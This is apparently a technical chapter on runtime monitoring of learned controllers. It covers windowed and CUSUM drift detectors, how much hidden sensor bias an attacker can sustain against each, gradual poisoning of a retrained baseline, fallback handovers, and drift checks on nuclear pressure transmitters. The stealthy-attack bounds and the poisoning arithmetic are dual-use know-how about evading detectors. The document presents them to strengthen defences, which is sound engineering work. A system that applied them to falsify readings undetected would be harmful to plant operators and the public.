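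| Monitor | Largest lasting bias | Extra water per day | Time to gain 1,000 litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sample limit of 4.89 | 4.89 sigma | 7,040 litres | 3.4 hours |
| 300-sample window, limit 4.89 | 0.28 sigma | 407 litres | 2.5 days |
| CUSUM with k = 0.15 | 0.15 sigma | 216 litres | 4.6 days |
| 8,192-sample window, limit 5.40 | 0.06 sigma | 86 litres | 11.6 days |

Even a shift of 0.06 sigma, too small to see in a plot of the readings, eventually fills the tank. The longer window gives someone more time to read a level gauge that the attacker does not control.

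A long window alone would allow a large bias for a short time, so the short windows are still needed. With all fifteen doubling windows, the 4,096-sample window limits the total bias over the first hour to 346 sigma, or 5.8 litres of water. The single-sample limit alone would allow 293 litres in the same hour.

These bounds apply to an attacker who can remove the sensor's noise as well as add an offset. An attacker who can only add an offset to noisy readings can shift them less without being detected. At an offset of 1.3 sigma, the single-sample limit already has about an even chance of raising an alarm within an hour.

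### Tests with and without memory

Urbina and colleagues reviewed earlier work on detecting attacks from a plant's physics and found that the vast majority used memoryless tests, which judge each residual separately. They compared such a test with a CUSUM on a room-sized water-treatment plant. One tank had a high-level warning at 0.8 metres and overflowed at 1.1 metres, so a hidden error of 0.3 metres was enough to spill water.

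The level sensor was manipulated 20 times without detection, for an average of 40 minutes each time. The memoryless test allowed large spills unless its limit was set so low that it raised many false alarms. The CUSUM test prevented spills while raising a false alarm every 170 minutes on average. That average is based on only about three false alarms, because it was measured over eight hours of normal operation.

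The CUSUM also did better than the memoryless test on recorded data from a large American water utility and in a simulated power grid. In the grid, the memoryless test was better only at limits so low that false alarms came every few seconds.

What an attacker could do undetected also depended on the model used to compute the residual. In the grid simulation, a model that used the controller's commands cut the possible deviation to about a tenth of what it was with a model that only extrapolated past readings. In the water plant's acidity control, with every model, an attacker could eventually push the water below pH 5 undetected, which is acidic enough to damage the plant's filters and pipes. This took more than five minutes with the most detailed model and less than three minutes with two simpler ones.

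Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, derive the advantage of memory as a formula. Their statistic z is the squared residual in units of its normal variance, added over all m sensors. The memoryless chi-squared test raises an alarm when z exceeds a limit α. The CUSUM adds up z − b, where the allowance b must be larger than m, because z averages m in normal operation. In the long run, the bound on the undetected error in the estimated state is larger under the chi-squared test by a factor of

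√(α/b)

In a simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors and a 2% false-alarm rate, α was 9.83 and b was 6, so the factor was 1.28. For two sensors and false-alarm rates of 1 to 10%, Murguia and Ruths say the factor is two or more, but their formula gives 1.5 to 2.1.

Squaring the residual loses much of the possible gain. With one sensor, b has to exceed 1, so an attacker who removes the noise can keep up a bias of just over 1 sigma. The CUSUM in the table keeps the sign of each residual, so positive and negative noise cancels, the allowance can be small, and the attacker can keep up a bias of only 0.15 sigma. The version that Urbina and colleagues tested adds up absolute values, which also discards the sign, so its allowance has to exceed 0.8 sigma for normally distributed noise.

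A monitor can also test the signs of the residuals directly. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes manipulations that a CUSUM misses but that leave non-random patterns in these signs. With symmetric noise, the probability of twenty positive residuals in a row is about one in a million, however small each residual is. An attacker who knows about the sign test can try to pass it too, but each added test reduces the range of manipulations that would go undetected.

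### When a small bias does large harm

The harm from a given bias depends on how the machine responds to it. Suppose an attacker controls all the sensors, so that the readings no longer correct the monitor's estimate of the machine's state. In the simplest case, the error e in that estimate follows

e(t+1) = F·e(t) + d

where d is the error that the undetected bias adds at each step. If F is 0.9, the error levels off at 10·d, and if F is 0.99, it levels off at 100·d. The tank has F = 1, so its error grows by d at every step without end. If F is greater than 1, the machine is unstable and the error grows exponentially. Murguia and Ruths therefore give a finite bound only for stable systems. A robot that has to balance is unstable, so a tight limit on the bias does not by itself limit the harm.

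The harm also depends on the controller. In their grid simulation, Urbina and colleagues manipulated an actuator while the sensors reported correctly. A controller with an integral term, which accumulates past errors, eventually returned the frequency to 60 Hz, although the temporary deviation could be large. A purely proportional controller left a lasting error. The integral term did not reduce the long-term harm from a falsified sensor, for the same reason that the thermostat with the biased thermometer kept the room too cold. A learned policy that computes each command from the latest readings alone has no accumulated term, so it may lack the integral term's protection against actuator manipulation.

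An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residual at zero while driving the machine into any state, so no choice of window or statistic will detect the drift.

### Gradual poisoning of the baseline

An attacker can also exploit a monitor that retrains on recent data, because an undetected bias becomes part of the next baseline. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this in *ANTIDOTE* (2009), using a detector that learned the normal traffic patterns of a large computer network. Moderate amounts of extra traffic in the training data made later attacks much harder to detect. The contamination could also build up over several rounds of retraining, so no single round looked unusual.

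Suppose a monitor with the fifteen doubling windows replaces its baseline every day with the average of the previous day. Under the bounds above, its longest window allows a lasting bias of 0.042 sigma. A frozen baseline would keep the total bias at that level, but daily replacement lets an attacker add another 0.042 sigma each day, or about 15 sigma in a year, without an alarm.

Discarding data that raised an alarm does not stop an attacker who keeps the manipulated data below the alarm limit. Rubinstein and colleagues defended against such attacks by fitting the model with robust statistics, which limit the influence of unusual samples. The median is a simple example. If an attacker raises 10% of the training samples by 4.8 sigma, the average moves by 0.48 sigma but the median by only about 0.14 sigma. Raising those samples further would move the average more but barely change the median.

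Robust statistics rely on most of the data being uncorrupted. If a biased sensor shifts every sample by 0.04 sigma, the median moves by 0.04 sigma too. Slow sensor drift shifts samples in this way, so the defence has to come from outside the recent data. The earlier recommendation for ordinary drift, to cap the distance between a new baseline and the original one, works here as well. With a cap of 0.5 sigma, the total undetected bias can't exceed about 0.54 sigma, however many times the monitor retrains. If a machine's normal behaviour really moves beyond the cap, the new baseline needs the same independent sensor check as the first one.

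### An early-warning test on a simulated drone

*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* tests a monitor against slowly growing manipulation of a simulated four-rotor drone running the PX4 autopilot. The monitor ran outside the autopilot and used only the data that a drone normally transmits. It predicted the drone's next state with a simplified flight model, averaged the size of the prediction error over a sliding window, and raised an alarm when this average exceeded its normal mean by 2.5 standard deviations.

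The researchers added either a slowly growing bias to the motion sensors or small irregular delays to the control loop. On average, the alarm came 6.8 seconds before visible instability with the bias and 5.1 seconds before it with the delays. When the monitor detected the bias, the median position error was still below 0.12 metres. The introduction instead gives times from the start of each disturbance, with alarms after about 12 seconds of the bias and 8 seconds of the delays. It also gives a time of about 40 seconds for an ordinary residual detector to react to the bias.

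None of the 20 normal flights caused a false alarm, but at 95% confidence the false alarm rate for such flights could still be as high as about 14%. The researchers do not report how many flights were manipulated.

The monitor also had an easier task than it would have against the attacker in Urbina and colleagues' work, because the bias kept growing until the drone became unstable, and nobody adjusted it to stay below the monitor's limit. The study therefore supports using a window to detect slow degradation, but it doesn't measure how much harm an informed attacker could do. The monitor's one-step prediction also has the weakness described earlier for the biased thermometer.

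### Measurements the attacker cannot reach

If better statistics only shrink the undetected bias, a designer can try to limit which measurements an attacker can falsify. In *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production*, Tadj (2026) simulated a food plant whose controller relies on an inventory count, an energy meter and a spoilage index. A CUSUM detector caught a simple falsification of the energy meter in 89% of runs, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. An attacker who knew the model, the readings and the detector's state could still raise the plant's cost measure by 93% without triggering an alarm.

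A second energy meter on an independent network path cut that increase to about 15%. If the attacker could reach both meters through the same path, the second meter made the harm worse. When the sensors were noisy, neither faster sampling nor more precise sensors reduced the harm. Errors in the attacker's copy of the model tended to reveal the manipulation.

In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) works out how many falsified measurements a monitor can tolerate. A learned controller runs a mobile network, and a fallback controller takes over when the monitor classifies the network as near an unsafe state. The monitor should keep the network safe without interrupting the learned controller while the network is well within its safe range.

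With noiseless measurements and immediate switching, a monitor can always tell safe from unsafe operation despite q falsified channels only if the state can still be determined after any 2q channels are removed. For example, guarding against one false flow meter takes three meters on the same pipe, so that one remains after any two are removed. If only two meters are installed and they disagree, either could be false. With a third, the false one can be identified because the two correct meters agree. When the condition fails, safe and unsafe operation can produce identical readings, so neither more computing power nor a better detector can tell them apart.

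The condition is easier to meet when the monitor has to determine only part of the state. In Al-Eryani's simulated network of six radio cells with eight measurement channels, the monitor tolerated one falsified channel when it had to determine the load of every cell, and three when it had to determine only the total load.

Trusted channels help even more. In the same network, phones influence six of the channels, while the base stations compute the others from their own records. With three trusted base-station counters, the monitor could determine the whole state without the phones, so it tolerated false data on all six phone channels at once. With two, it tolerated only one false channel. Two counters in neighbouring cells worked better than two far apart.

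Noise adds a further requirement. Al-Eryani's monitor considers every state that fits the readings and switches to the fallback if any of them is too close to danger. This keeps the network safe as long as the noise stays within its assumed bound and the fallback works, but the monitor may switch needlessly. It avoids needless switching only if

γ ≥ 2v/(τ − τ₀)

Here v is the bound on the noise, τ is the level at which the monitor switches, and τ₀ is the level up to which the learned controller should run undisturbed. The margin γ measures how visible the hardest-to-detect change in safety is in the remaining channels. With γ = 0.913, τ = 0.30 and τ₀ = 0.20, the monitor can tolerate noise up to about 0.046.

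A designer should check this margin, not just whether the channels determine the state. When Al-Eryani estimated the network model from data, an error of about 0.14% raised the apparent number of tolerable false channels from one to three, although the margin hardly changed. The analysis assumes a linear model and an attacker who always falsifies the same channels.

Some monitors actively test the measurements. In physical watermarking, the controller adds a small known signal to its commands and checks that the readings respond to it. Readings replayed from a recording would not respond. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) warns that the loss of control performance caused by the added signal may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems.

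Even if a monitor meets Al-Eryani's conditions, an attacker who can push the network's real state up to the switching level can force the fallback to take over at will, without falsifying a reading. In a simulation that added phone traffic to one cell, the fallback kept the network safe at two extra sessions per period but failed at five, because the load exceeded what it could handle.

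## Acting on an alarm in time

An alarm protects a machine only if the response takes effect before the machine becomes unsafe:

detection delay + decision time + switching time < time to hazard

Decision time is how long an operator or a program takes to choose a response, and switching time is how long the response takes to work.

### How much time the alarm leaves

Suppose the machine in the running example becomes unsafe once the mean has shifted by 1 sigma, which takes 1,000 seconds at a drift of 0.001 sigma a second. The single-sample limit is usually too slow. It typically takes about 2,060 seconds to raise an alarm, and does so within 1,000 seconds in only 1% of runs. With windows of 1 and 300 samples, the alarm comes after about 440 seconds, which leaves about 560 seconds for the decision and the switch.

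A designer also has to allow for late alarms. Noise can delay the rise of the 300-sample average, but the alarm sounds within 619 seconds in at least 99.9% of runs. If the operator takes five minutes to decide and the switch takes another minute, the response in those runs is complete by 979 seconds, with 21 seconds to spare. An operator who takes ten minutes to decide is too late even after a typical alarm.

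Faster drift is harder to stop, because the time to hazard shrinks faster than the detection delay. The table uses the fifteen doubling windows.

| Drift, in sigma per second | Time to hazard | Typical detection delay | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100,000 s | 10,000 s | 25 hours |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 s | 2,200 s | 2.2 hours |
| 0.001 | 1,000 s | 465 s | 535 s |
| 0.003 | 333 s | 223 s | 110 s |
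| 0.01 | 100 s | 100 s | None |

In the last case, no choice of window would give an alarm in time, but a sensor with half the noise would, because the alarm would then come after about 64 seconds. Hopper had the same problem more severely, since it fell before any detector had enough data.

Some hazards also leave no time for a human decision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds.

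The time to hazard ends at the last moment when a response can still work, which may come well before any visible failure. *RESCUE* (2026) looked for this moment in 66 failed runs of a robot policy on simulated household tasks by restarting each run from saved points. Only 14 runs had a point from which the policy was likely to succeed if it continued. In those 14, the last such point came at a median of step 44 out of 220. Among those where the robot dropped an object, it came a median of 34 steps before the drop.

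A scripted recovery move raised the number of recoverable runs from 14 to 33 and moved the median last point to step 64. But when the researchers added noise to the robot's movements, the same script reduced the number of recoverable runs, in one case from 50 of 51 to 43. The time to hazard therefore has to be measured for the response the machine will use.

### Matching the response to the window

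A machine can respond to an alarm by logging it, asking for an inspection, restricting its operating range, recalibrating a sensor or model, or handing over to the fallback controller. The length of the window that raised the alarm helps in choosing a response, because a window of n samples reaches the limit of 5.40 only if its average has shifted by at least 5.40/√n sigma. The following scheme suits the running example, where the hazard is at 1 sigma.

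| Longest window that has crossed its limit | Smallest average shift | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 samples | 3.8 sigma | Log the reading and wait for the 4-sample window |
| 4 to 16 samples | 1.35 sigma | Hand over to the fallback controller automatically |
| 32 to 512 samples | 0.24 sigma | Restrict the operating range and call an operator |
| 1,024 to 16,384 samples | 0.04 sigma | Log, inspect, then recalibrate if the inspection finds the cause |

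Waiting for the 4-sample window keeps most single glitches from causing a handover. A glitch clipped to 8 sigma gives that window a statistic of about 4, which is below the limit, while a lasting 6-sigma jump exceeds the limit after two or three samples. Waiting adds a delay of about one sample. A jump of this size is already past the hazard level, so the scheme works only if the machine can withstand that level for a few seconds.

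The table gives the first response, but later evidence can change it. A sudden fault sets off the short-window alarms first and the long-window alarms later, so a handover has to stay in force when the longer windows alarm too. A slow drift may set off a long-window alarm first and then speed up, so the monitor should keep estimating the shift and its slope, and hand over when the estimated time left falls to the time a handover needs.

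Restricting the operating range leaves more time to respond if it moves the machine further from the hazard. For example, a robot arm that slows down needs less torque from a weak motor. The restriction can also keep a later handover possible. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes how to change a robot's normal operation so that its fallback plan stays feasible at every moment. For a drone whose fallback is to land, that could mean staying within reach of clear ground.

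Gao and colleagues point out that an alert alone does not ensure safety. If the expected wait for an operator exceeds the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe action to take while it waits. They also recommend ranking fallback responses by whether they still work without the failed component, since a planned stop cannot work if it relies on a brake that has failed.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

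The usual design for a handover is the Simplex architecture. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* describes its three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a baseline controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. Here the learned controller is the advanced one and the fallback controller is the baseline.

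The system has to switch to the fallback while recovery is still possible. Al-Eryani defines three nested sets of states. The outermost is the safe set. Within it, the recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback can bring the machine back without leaving the safe set. The innermost is the trigger set, where the monitor raises no alarm. If the monitor first reacts in a state that is safe but no longer recoverable, it is too late.

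Take a machine whose deviation x grows by 10% per sample unless a command corrects it:

x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t)

Suppose x grows by 10% per step without control, is safe up to 10, and the fallback's strongest command subtracts 0.8. From x = 7, the fallback brings x to 7.7 − 0.8 = 6.9 and then further down. From x = 9, it can only bring x to 9.9 − 0.8 = 9.1, so x keeps growing even though 9 is a safe value. The edge of the recoverable set is 0.8/0.1 = 8, where the strongest command exactly cancels the growth.

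The trigger has to be even lower, because the learned controller can keep acting until the fallback takes over. If it can push outwards with a command of 0.5, it can move x from 6.8 to 8 in one sample, so the trigger must be below about 6.8 even if the fallback takes over at the next sample, and below about 4.8 if the handover takes two samples longer. Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have stronger commands than the learned controller, because otherwise the fallback may be unable to undo what the learned controller did.

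The fallback also needs trustworthy measurements, because one that reads the same biased thermometer would keep the room just as cold. The fallback in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* uses only the measurements that remain reliable after the alarm. It aims for states that it can hold with those measurements alone, such as a drone at rest on the ground.

Recovery can also cause damage. *RISK* (2026), a method for auditing industrial control systems, calls a recovery infeasible if it breaks the limit it was meant to protect or doesn't finish in the allowed time. It calls a recovery unsafe if it breaks a different limit on the way. For example, draining an overfull tank into a second tank until the second one overflows would be unsafe.

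Switching earlier is not always better within the recoverable set. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) chooses the switching time with a score that rewards improvement over keeping the current controller and penalizes abrupt handovers. Once the current path loses its recovery guarantee, the method excludes all later switching times, even if the path re-enters the guaranteed region.

A gradual handover avoids the jolt. In Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, the command is a weighted average:

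command = (1 − λ)·learned command + λ·safe command

The weight λ on the safe command rises from 0 to 1 as the safety margin shrinks. If the learned command is 10, the safe command is 2 and λ is 0.25, the machine receives 8. Blending suits a controller that is still learning, because a hard switch makes the executed command independent of the learned policy, which removes the signal that would teach the policy to avoid the danger. But a blend of two commands can be worse than either. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands steers the machine straight into it.

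### Finding the cause before retraining

Retraining in response to drift can make things worse if the policy is not at fault. *AURORA*, which uses language models to redesign controllers built on a simplified model of the machine, first sorts the problem into one of three classes. It does this using averages over 50 steps, with errors expressed as a share of the measured or reference value.

| Class | Main signs | What to redesign |
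|---|---|---|
| The model's structure no longer fits | Model error above 15%, and recent motion contains patterns that the model cannot represent | The structure of the model |
| The model's parameters have drifted | Model error above 15% and rising over at least three windows, but the structure still fits | The parameters of the model |
| The controller is inadequate | Tracking error above 10% with model error below 5%, and actuators near their limits or small stability margins | The controller |

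*AURORA* chose the right class 91% of the time in tests with injected faults on five systems. Its proof that the classes can be told apart assumes linear models, slow parameter drift and little noise. The old controller keeps running during the redesign, so if the redesign takes longer than the time to hazard, the fallback has to take over first.

The procedure starts late for slow drift because it begins only when tracking error is high, and feedback can keep tracking error near zero for months. Starting it from a residual alarm would avoid this delay. The procedure's test for rising error is also weak. Successive windows share 80% of their samples, and with independent noise and no drift, the error rises across three windows in a row by chance a quarter of the time.

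The classes also leave out faulty sensors. The weak pump and the faulty flow meter described earlier both give a model error of 25% of the reading, so both could be mistaken for parameter drift. Refitting the model is reasonable for the pump, but for the meter it would remove the residual and leave the true flow 25% too high. An engineer should therefore check the sensors against an independent instrument first, then compare commanded with actual actuator positions, and retrain the policy only if the machine still matches its model.

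An exact diagnosis is not always necessary. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) describes a repair system for networked devices that looks for an action that is safe under all the plausible causes and escalates the case if it finds none. Its verified recovery rate was 92.4%, slightly higher than its exact diagnosis rate of about 91.8%. It escalated 9.8% of cases, so the recovery rate presumably excludes some of those. For a learned controller, slowing down may be a safe response whether the cause is a weak motor or a biased speed sensor.

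### When the controller may recover by itself

A controller that adapts to faults often performs worse before it recovers. If a spacecraft's actuator starts pushing in the wrong direction, the controller can infer the fault and reverse its commands only after the spacecraft has moved the wrong way. A monitor that switches away from the controller at the first threshold breach may do so just before it recovers.

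*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) found that a shield that locks a simulated spacecraft into a safe hold could suppress the better of two controllers. The better one, an adaptive controller, could recover from 97.8% of reversed actuators and 94.4% of faults in actuator strength, while a conventional controller that did not account for faults recovered from none.

Shojaei's remedy is a recovery deadline. The shield gives the learned controller time to adapt and takes over if the controller has not recovered by then. This kept the learned controller in control 94.5% of the time while still catching failures to recover.

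The deadline comes from split-conformal calibration, which turns past cases into a statistical guarantee. With 199 recorded recovery times, for example, an engineer can sort them from shortest to longest and use the 190th as the deadline. A new recovery then takes longer than the deadline at most 5% of the time, if it comes from the same mix of faults and conditions as the recorded ones. This condition matters because, outside the range of faults used in training, Shojaei's retrained controller recovered only 57 to 67% of the time, and four times as much data from inside the range made it worse.

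A statistical deadline is also based on how long recovery usually takes, which may be longer than the machine can safely wait. If 95% of recoveries finish within 40 seconds but the machine can safely wait only 30, the fallback must take over before 30 seconds have passed. With slow drift, an adaptive controller may compensate continuously, so no breach occurs to start the timer. In the pump example, adaptation uses up the reserve while performance stays normal, so the system needs a limit on the remaining reserve as well as a deadline.

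Where engineers trust a model of the machine, they can derive the deadline from it. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) simulates an adaptive controller that returned to the safe set in 0.528 seconds, against a proven bound of 2.324 seconds. A controller without a margin for model error returned after 0.707 seconds but then left the set again. The monitor should therefore count a recovery only after the machine has stayed in the safe set for a while.

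Another option is to judge in advance whether the controller can adapt fast enough. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that predicts how much adaptation a coming change will require and tightens the safety constraints if the controller has not managed that much before. Safety violations decreased mostly during early adaptation, and the evaluation does not fully cover the resulting loss in task performance.

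### Choosing actions under a budget

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* goes furthest in treating the response to an alarm as a trade-off. Its system, Drift2Act, uses changes in a classifier's inputs, confidence and calibration to estimate the probabilities of four cases: no drift, a change in the inputs, a change in the relation between inputs and answers, and a change limited to a subgroup. It then weighs each action's expected benefit against its drawbacks. The total number of labels (correct answers obtained on request) is capped, and after retraining or rolling back to an older model, the system must wait a minimum time before taking that same action again.

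A separate check decides whether the classifier may keep answering. Drift2Act requests labels for a random sample of recent inputs and computes an upper bound on the recent error rate:

upper bound = error rate in the sample + allowance for sampling error

If the bound is below the target, the system can use actions that take few resources, such as recalibration. Otherwise it stops answering or passes cases to someone else, and prepares to retrain or roll back. The bound holds at every step with a chosen probability, so frequent checking does not weaken it.

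That assurance can require many labels. Suppose the true error rate is 5% and the target is 10%. A single check at 95% confidence needs about 600 labels under Hoeffding's inequality, a simple general bound, and a little over 100 under a bound designed for right-or-wrong answers. Repeated checks need more labels.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* reports almost no safety violations, fast recovery and moderate resource use on two image collections and a synthetic stream. It also reports better results than retraining on a schedule, adapting continuously or only raising alarms.

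These tests, including the gradual-drift test described earlier, used classifiers rather than physical controllers, so their results do not carry over to control. A walking robot cannot skip its next step the way a classifier can decline to answer with little loss. The error rate is also an average over a window of recent inputs, so it lags behind a steady rise in errors by about half the window, in addition to any delay in the labels. Keeping evidence of drift separate from permission to operate still makes sense for controllers.

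### Resetting and returning control

After a repair, the long windows still contain samples from the fault. A 6-sigma fault that lasts one minute adds 360 sigma to the running total, which can keep the 4,096-sample window above its limit for over an hour. The operator should clear the stored totals after a confirmed repair. The longest window then takes 4.6 hours to refill, during which the monitor is less sensitive to very slow drift.

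Clearing the totals without a repair does little harm as long as the baseline stays frozen. In the example, the drift first raises an alarm at 465 seconds. If the operator clears the totals then, the alarm returns after about two minutes because the shift is still there. Replacing the baseline at the same time would hide the shift.

Returning control to the learned controller is harder than taking it away. In the original Simplex design, the fallback controller stays in charge after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the neural controller and retrains it after unsafe commands. A lack of alarms after the switch is not enough reason to return control, because a cautious fallback may avoid the movements that reveal a weak joint. The monitor needs a separate baseline for the fallback, and the learned controller should first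 run alongside it without control so that engineers can compare their commands.

If control returns to the learned controller too easily, the two controllers may alternate, and rapid switching can itself destabilize a machine. It helps to require a minimum time between switches (a dwell time) and to set a stricter limit for returning to the learned controller than for leaving it. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives a path-following robot several fallback controllers with different speeds, and inside a certain region the robot stays stable however often it switches between them, so it needs no dwell time there.

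Unnecessary handovers also add up. If every alarm triggers a handover, with about 32 false alarms a year and a real sudden fault once in ten years, there are about 315 needless handovers for each necessary one. Under the scheme above, only the windows of 4, 8 and 16 samples trigger an immediate handover. They have a fifth of the false-alarm budget, so the ratio falls to about 63 to one. Even then, the handovers do more harm than good if each needless one causes more than 1/63 of the damage that a necessary one prevents.

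## Use in safety-critical machinery

In nuclear plants, a drift alarm usually leads to a calibration check at the next refuelling shutdown. These plants have monitored sensors for drift for many years, but the sensors belong to conventional machinery, so this experience provides little direct evidence about learned controllers. Automatic insulin delivery needs a much faster response, and the monitor described below has been tested only in simulation.

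| Example | What the monitor checks | Learned controller? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B nuclear plant, UK | Pressure, level and flow sensors | No | In service |
| Vogtle 1 and 2 nuclear units, US | Pressure, level and flow sensors | No | Approved for use |
| Artificial pancreas | Insulin commands | Not described as learned | Simulated |

### Comparing redundant transmitters

A pressure transmitter measures pressure and sends the reading to the control room and the safety systems. Suppose a reactor shuts down automatically when the measured pressure reaches 160 bar. If the transmitter reads 2 bar low, the shutdown will not start until the true pressure is 162 bar. The automatic shutdown, or trip, reacts quickly to a sudden rise in pressure, but detecting drift in its own sensor requires a slower check.

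Technicians traditionally calibrate every transmitter by hand while the plant is shut down for refuelling. According to the *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, only about 10% of the transmitters needed adjustment.

Plants often have three or four transmitters measuring the same quantity, so engineers can compare them while the plant runs. Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), a US company, developed the method that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed. AMS's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021) describes the steps:

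1. Remove spikes, gaps and stuck values from the recorded data.
2. Estimate the true value at each sample from the whole group.
3. Subtract this estimate from each transmitter's reading.
4. Average the differences over a period and compare each average with a limit.

Engineers repeat this for startup, for each month of normal operation and for shutdown.

The simplest estimate is the group's average, but a drifting transmitter shifts the average towards its own reading. If one of four transmitters drifts by 1% of its range, the average moves by 0.25%. The drifting transmitter appears to be off by 0.75%, and the other three by 0.25% in the opposite direction. With a limit of 1%, the drift has to reach 1.33% before the monitor flags it, or 1.5% in a group of three. In the group of four, a drift of 4% makes the three healthy transmitters reach the limit too.

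AMS therefore excludes from the average any transmitter that has drifted too far. It identifies that transmitter with a second technique, called parity space. The method works with three or four transmitters, but with only two, as with the flow meters earlier, it cannot identify which one is wrong.

At the end of an operating cycle, an engineer classifies each transmitter as bad if it exceeded its limit in most periods and good if it never did. If a transmitter exceeded its limit once or twice, the engineer considers its location and what the plant was doing at the time, and generally flags it if any doubt remains. In one cycle of about 18 months at Sizewell B, one of four level transmitters exceeded its limit at startup, in every monthly analysis and at shutdown.

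### Where the limits come from

The earlier formulas set limits from random noise, but a month of readings contains so many samples that much of the noise averages out. Fixed errors in each measuring channel remain no matter how long the window is. AMS therefore calculates its limits from the combined uncertainties of every component between the transmitter and the stored data. The public version of its method leaves out the details.

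Engineers commonly combine independent uncertainties by adding their squares and taking the square root. For example, uncertainties of 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2% of the range combine to about 0.62%. A limit well below that would flag many channels that were working normally.

The draft evaluation gives no universal number for the limit. It says the limit should be stricter than the plant's "as-found" tolerance, the range within which technicians expect to find a working instrument when they test it. But the limit should not be so strict that it flags good transmitters unnecessarily. A plant may calculate its limit differently if it describes the method in its application.

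Commercial pressure can push alarm limits upwards. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that utilities fear false alarms far more than missed ones because false alarms can mean lost revenue. A milder consequence is a needless calibration check, which technicians do during a planned shutdown and would have done anyway under the traditional schedule.

### When the transmitters drift together

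If all four transmitters drift by the same amount, their differences from the average stay at zero. If three of the four drift upwards by 1%, the average rises by 0.75%, so the healthy transmitter reads 0.75% below the average and the three faulty ones read only 0.25% above it. The monitor therefore flags the healthy one first. Technicians then find nothing wrong with it, so the flag looks like an ordinary false alarm.

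Before an audit, NRC staff asked AMS about sensors that drift together (AMS, 2021). They knew of a US plant where three of four sensors had done so, and they cited six pressure switches for reactor water level that had all shifted by about the same amount in the same direction because of their design. AMS replied that those switches were a different kind of device from the transmitters it proposed to monitor. It had found no shared drift in calibration records from more than 40 plants or in 15 years of data from Sizewell B.

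The NRC staff pointed out that the transmitters in the records had been calibrated frequently, so the records could not show how they would behave if they went much longer without calibration. An NRC approval from 2000 had required plants to calibrate at least one transmitter in each group at every refuelling, and every transmitter at least once in eight years. AMS wanted to calibrate only the transmitters that its monitor flagged.

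The two sides settled on a "backstop", a maximum time that a group can run before technicians calibrate at least one of its transmitters against a traceable standard. Calibrating any one transmitter is enough to reveal a drift that the whole group shares. If a group drifted by 0.1% of its range a year, for example, an eight-year backstop would let the error grow to 0.8%. Groups with a higher risk of shared drift get shorter backstops. Sizewell B calibrates one transmitter from each group in addition to those that the monitor flags.

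Identical learned controllers would have the same weakness as the transmitters. Comparing ten robots that run the same policy could reveal a worn motor in one of them, but not an error that a software update had introduced into all ten. The robots would also need an occasional check against something outside the group.

### How well the comparison works

At Sizewell B, technicians kept calibrating transmitters by hand while the monitor was in use, so the two methods could be compared. The draft evaluation reports three results:

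- The monitor and the manual calibration agreed in 81.8% of cases.
- In 17.7%, the monitor flagged a transmitter in which the manual calibration found no significant drift.
- In about 0.5%, the manual calibration found a fault that the monitor had missed.

The agreement rate alone is a poor measure of how well the monitor finds drift. If 10% of transmitters need adjustment, a monitor that never flagged anything would still have a 90% agreement rate with the manual calibration.

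The 0.5% figure is more informative, but its meaning depends on how many transmitters had drifted. If 10% had, the monitor missed one in twenty of them and flagged about 27% of all transmitters. Nearly two thirds of those flags were needless, but the plant could still skip almost three quarters of its manual calibrations. If only 2% had drifted, the monitor missed a quarter of them, and more than nine in ten flags were needless.

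AMS puts the failure rate of manual calibration at about 5%, compared with about 1% for on-line monitoring. In the wider set of comparisons that the NRC considered, most of the few disagreements between the two methods probably came from errors in the manual procedure or its test equipment. The NRC staff accepted the 0.5% of missed faults partly for this reason. But if manual results are sometimes wrong, some of the apparent false alarms may also have been correct.

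### Slow responses and untested ranges

Some faults do not change a transmitter's average reading. The draft evaluation lists 35 ways three types of transmitter can fail, and comparing readings for drift can reveal 31 of them. The other four are changes in the fluid inside the transmitter, counted once for each type, and blocked holes that restrict the fluid's flow in one type. This blockage slows the transmitter's response.

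A slow transmitter can be accurate at steady pressure but give a wrong reading in an emergency. If its reading lags by two seconds and the pressure falls by 1 bar a second, it reads 2 bar too high. AMS looks for such faults by recording the small natural fluctuations in the signal at a high rate, such as 2,000 samples a second, because a slow transmitter smooths out the fastest fluctuations. This check needs a separate recording system, since plant computers do not normally sample that fast, and it works only where the pressure fluctuates enough.

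The complete method therefore monitors drift and response speed on very different time scales. The automatic trip and the plant's other routine tests continue unchanged alongside the fast recording.

Normal operation may also cover only a small part of a transmitter's range. If a transmitter always reads 2% below the true pressure, its error is 1% of the range at the midpoint but 1.8% at a trip setting of 90%. Data from startup and shutdown help because the pressure then passes through more of the range. If the data still do not give enough assurance that the transmitter is accurate at the trip setting, the plant has to leave it out of the programme and keep calibrating it on a fixed schedule. A learned controller's baseline has a similar gap if it contains no data from the conditions in which the fallback would be needed.

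### What the nuclear rules require

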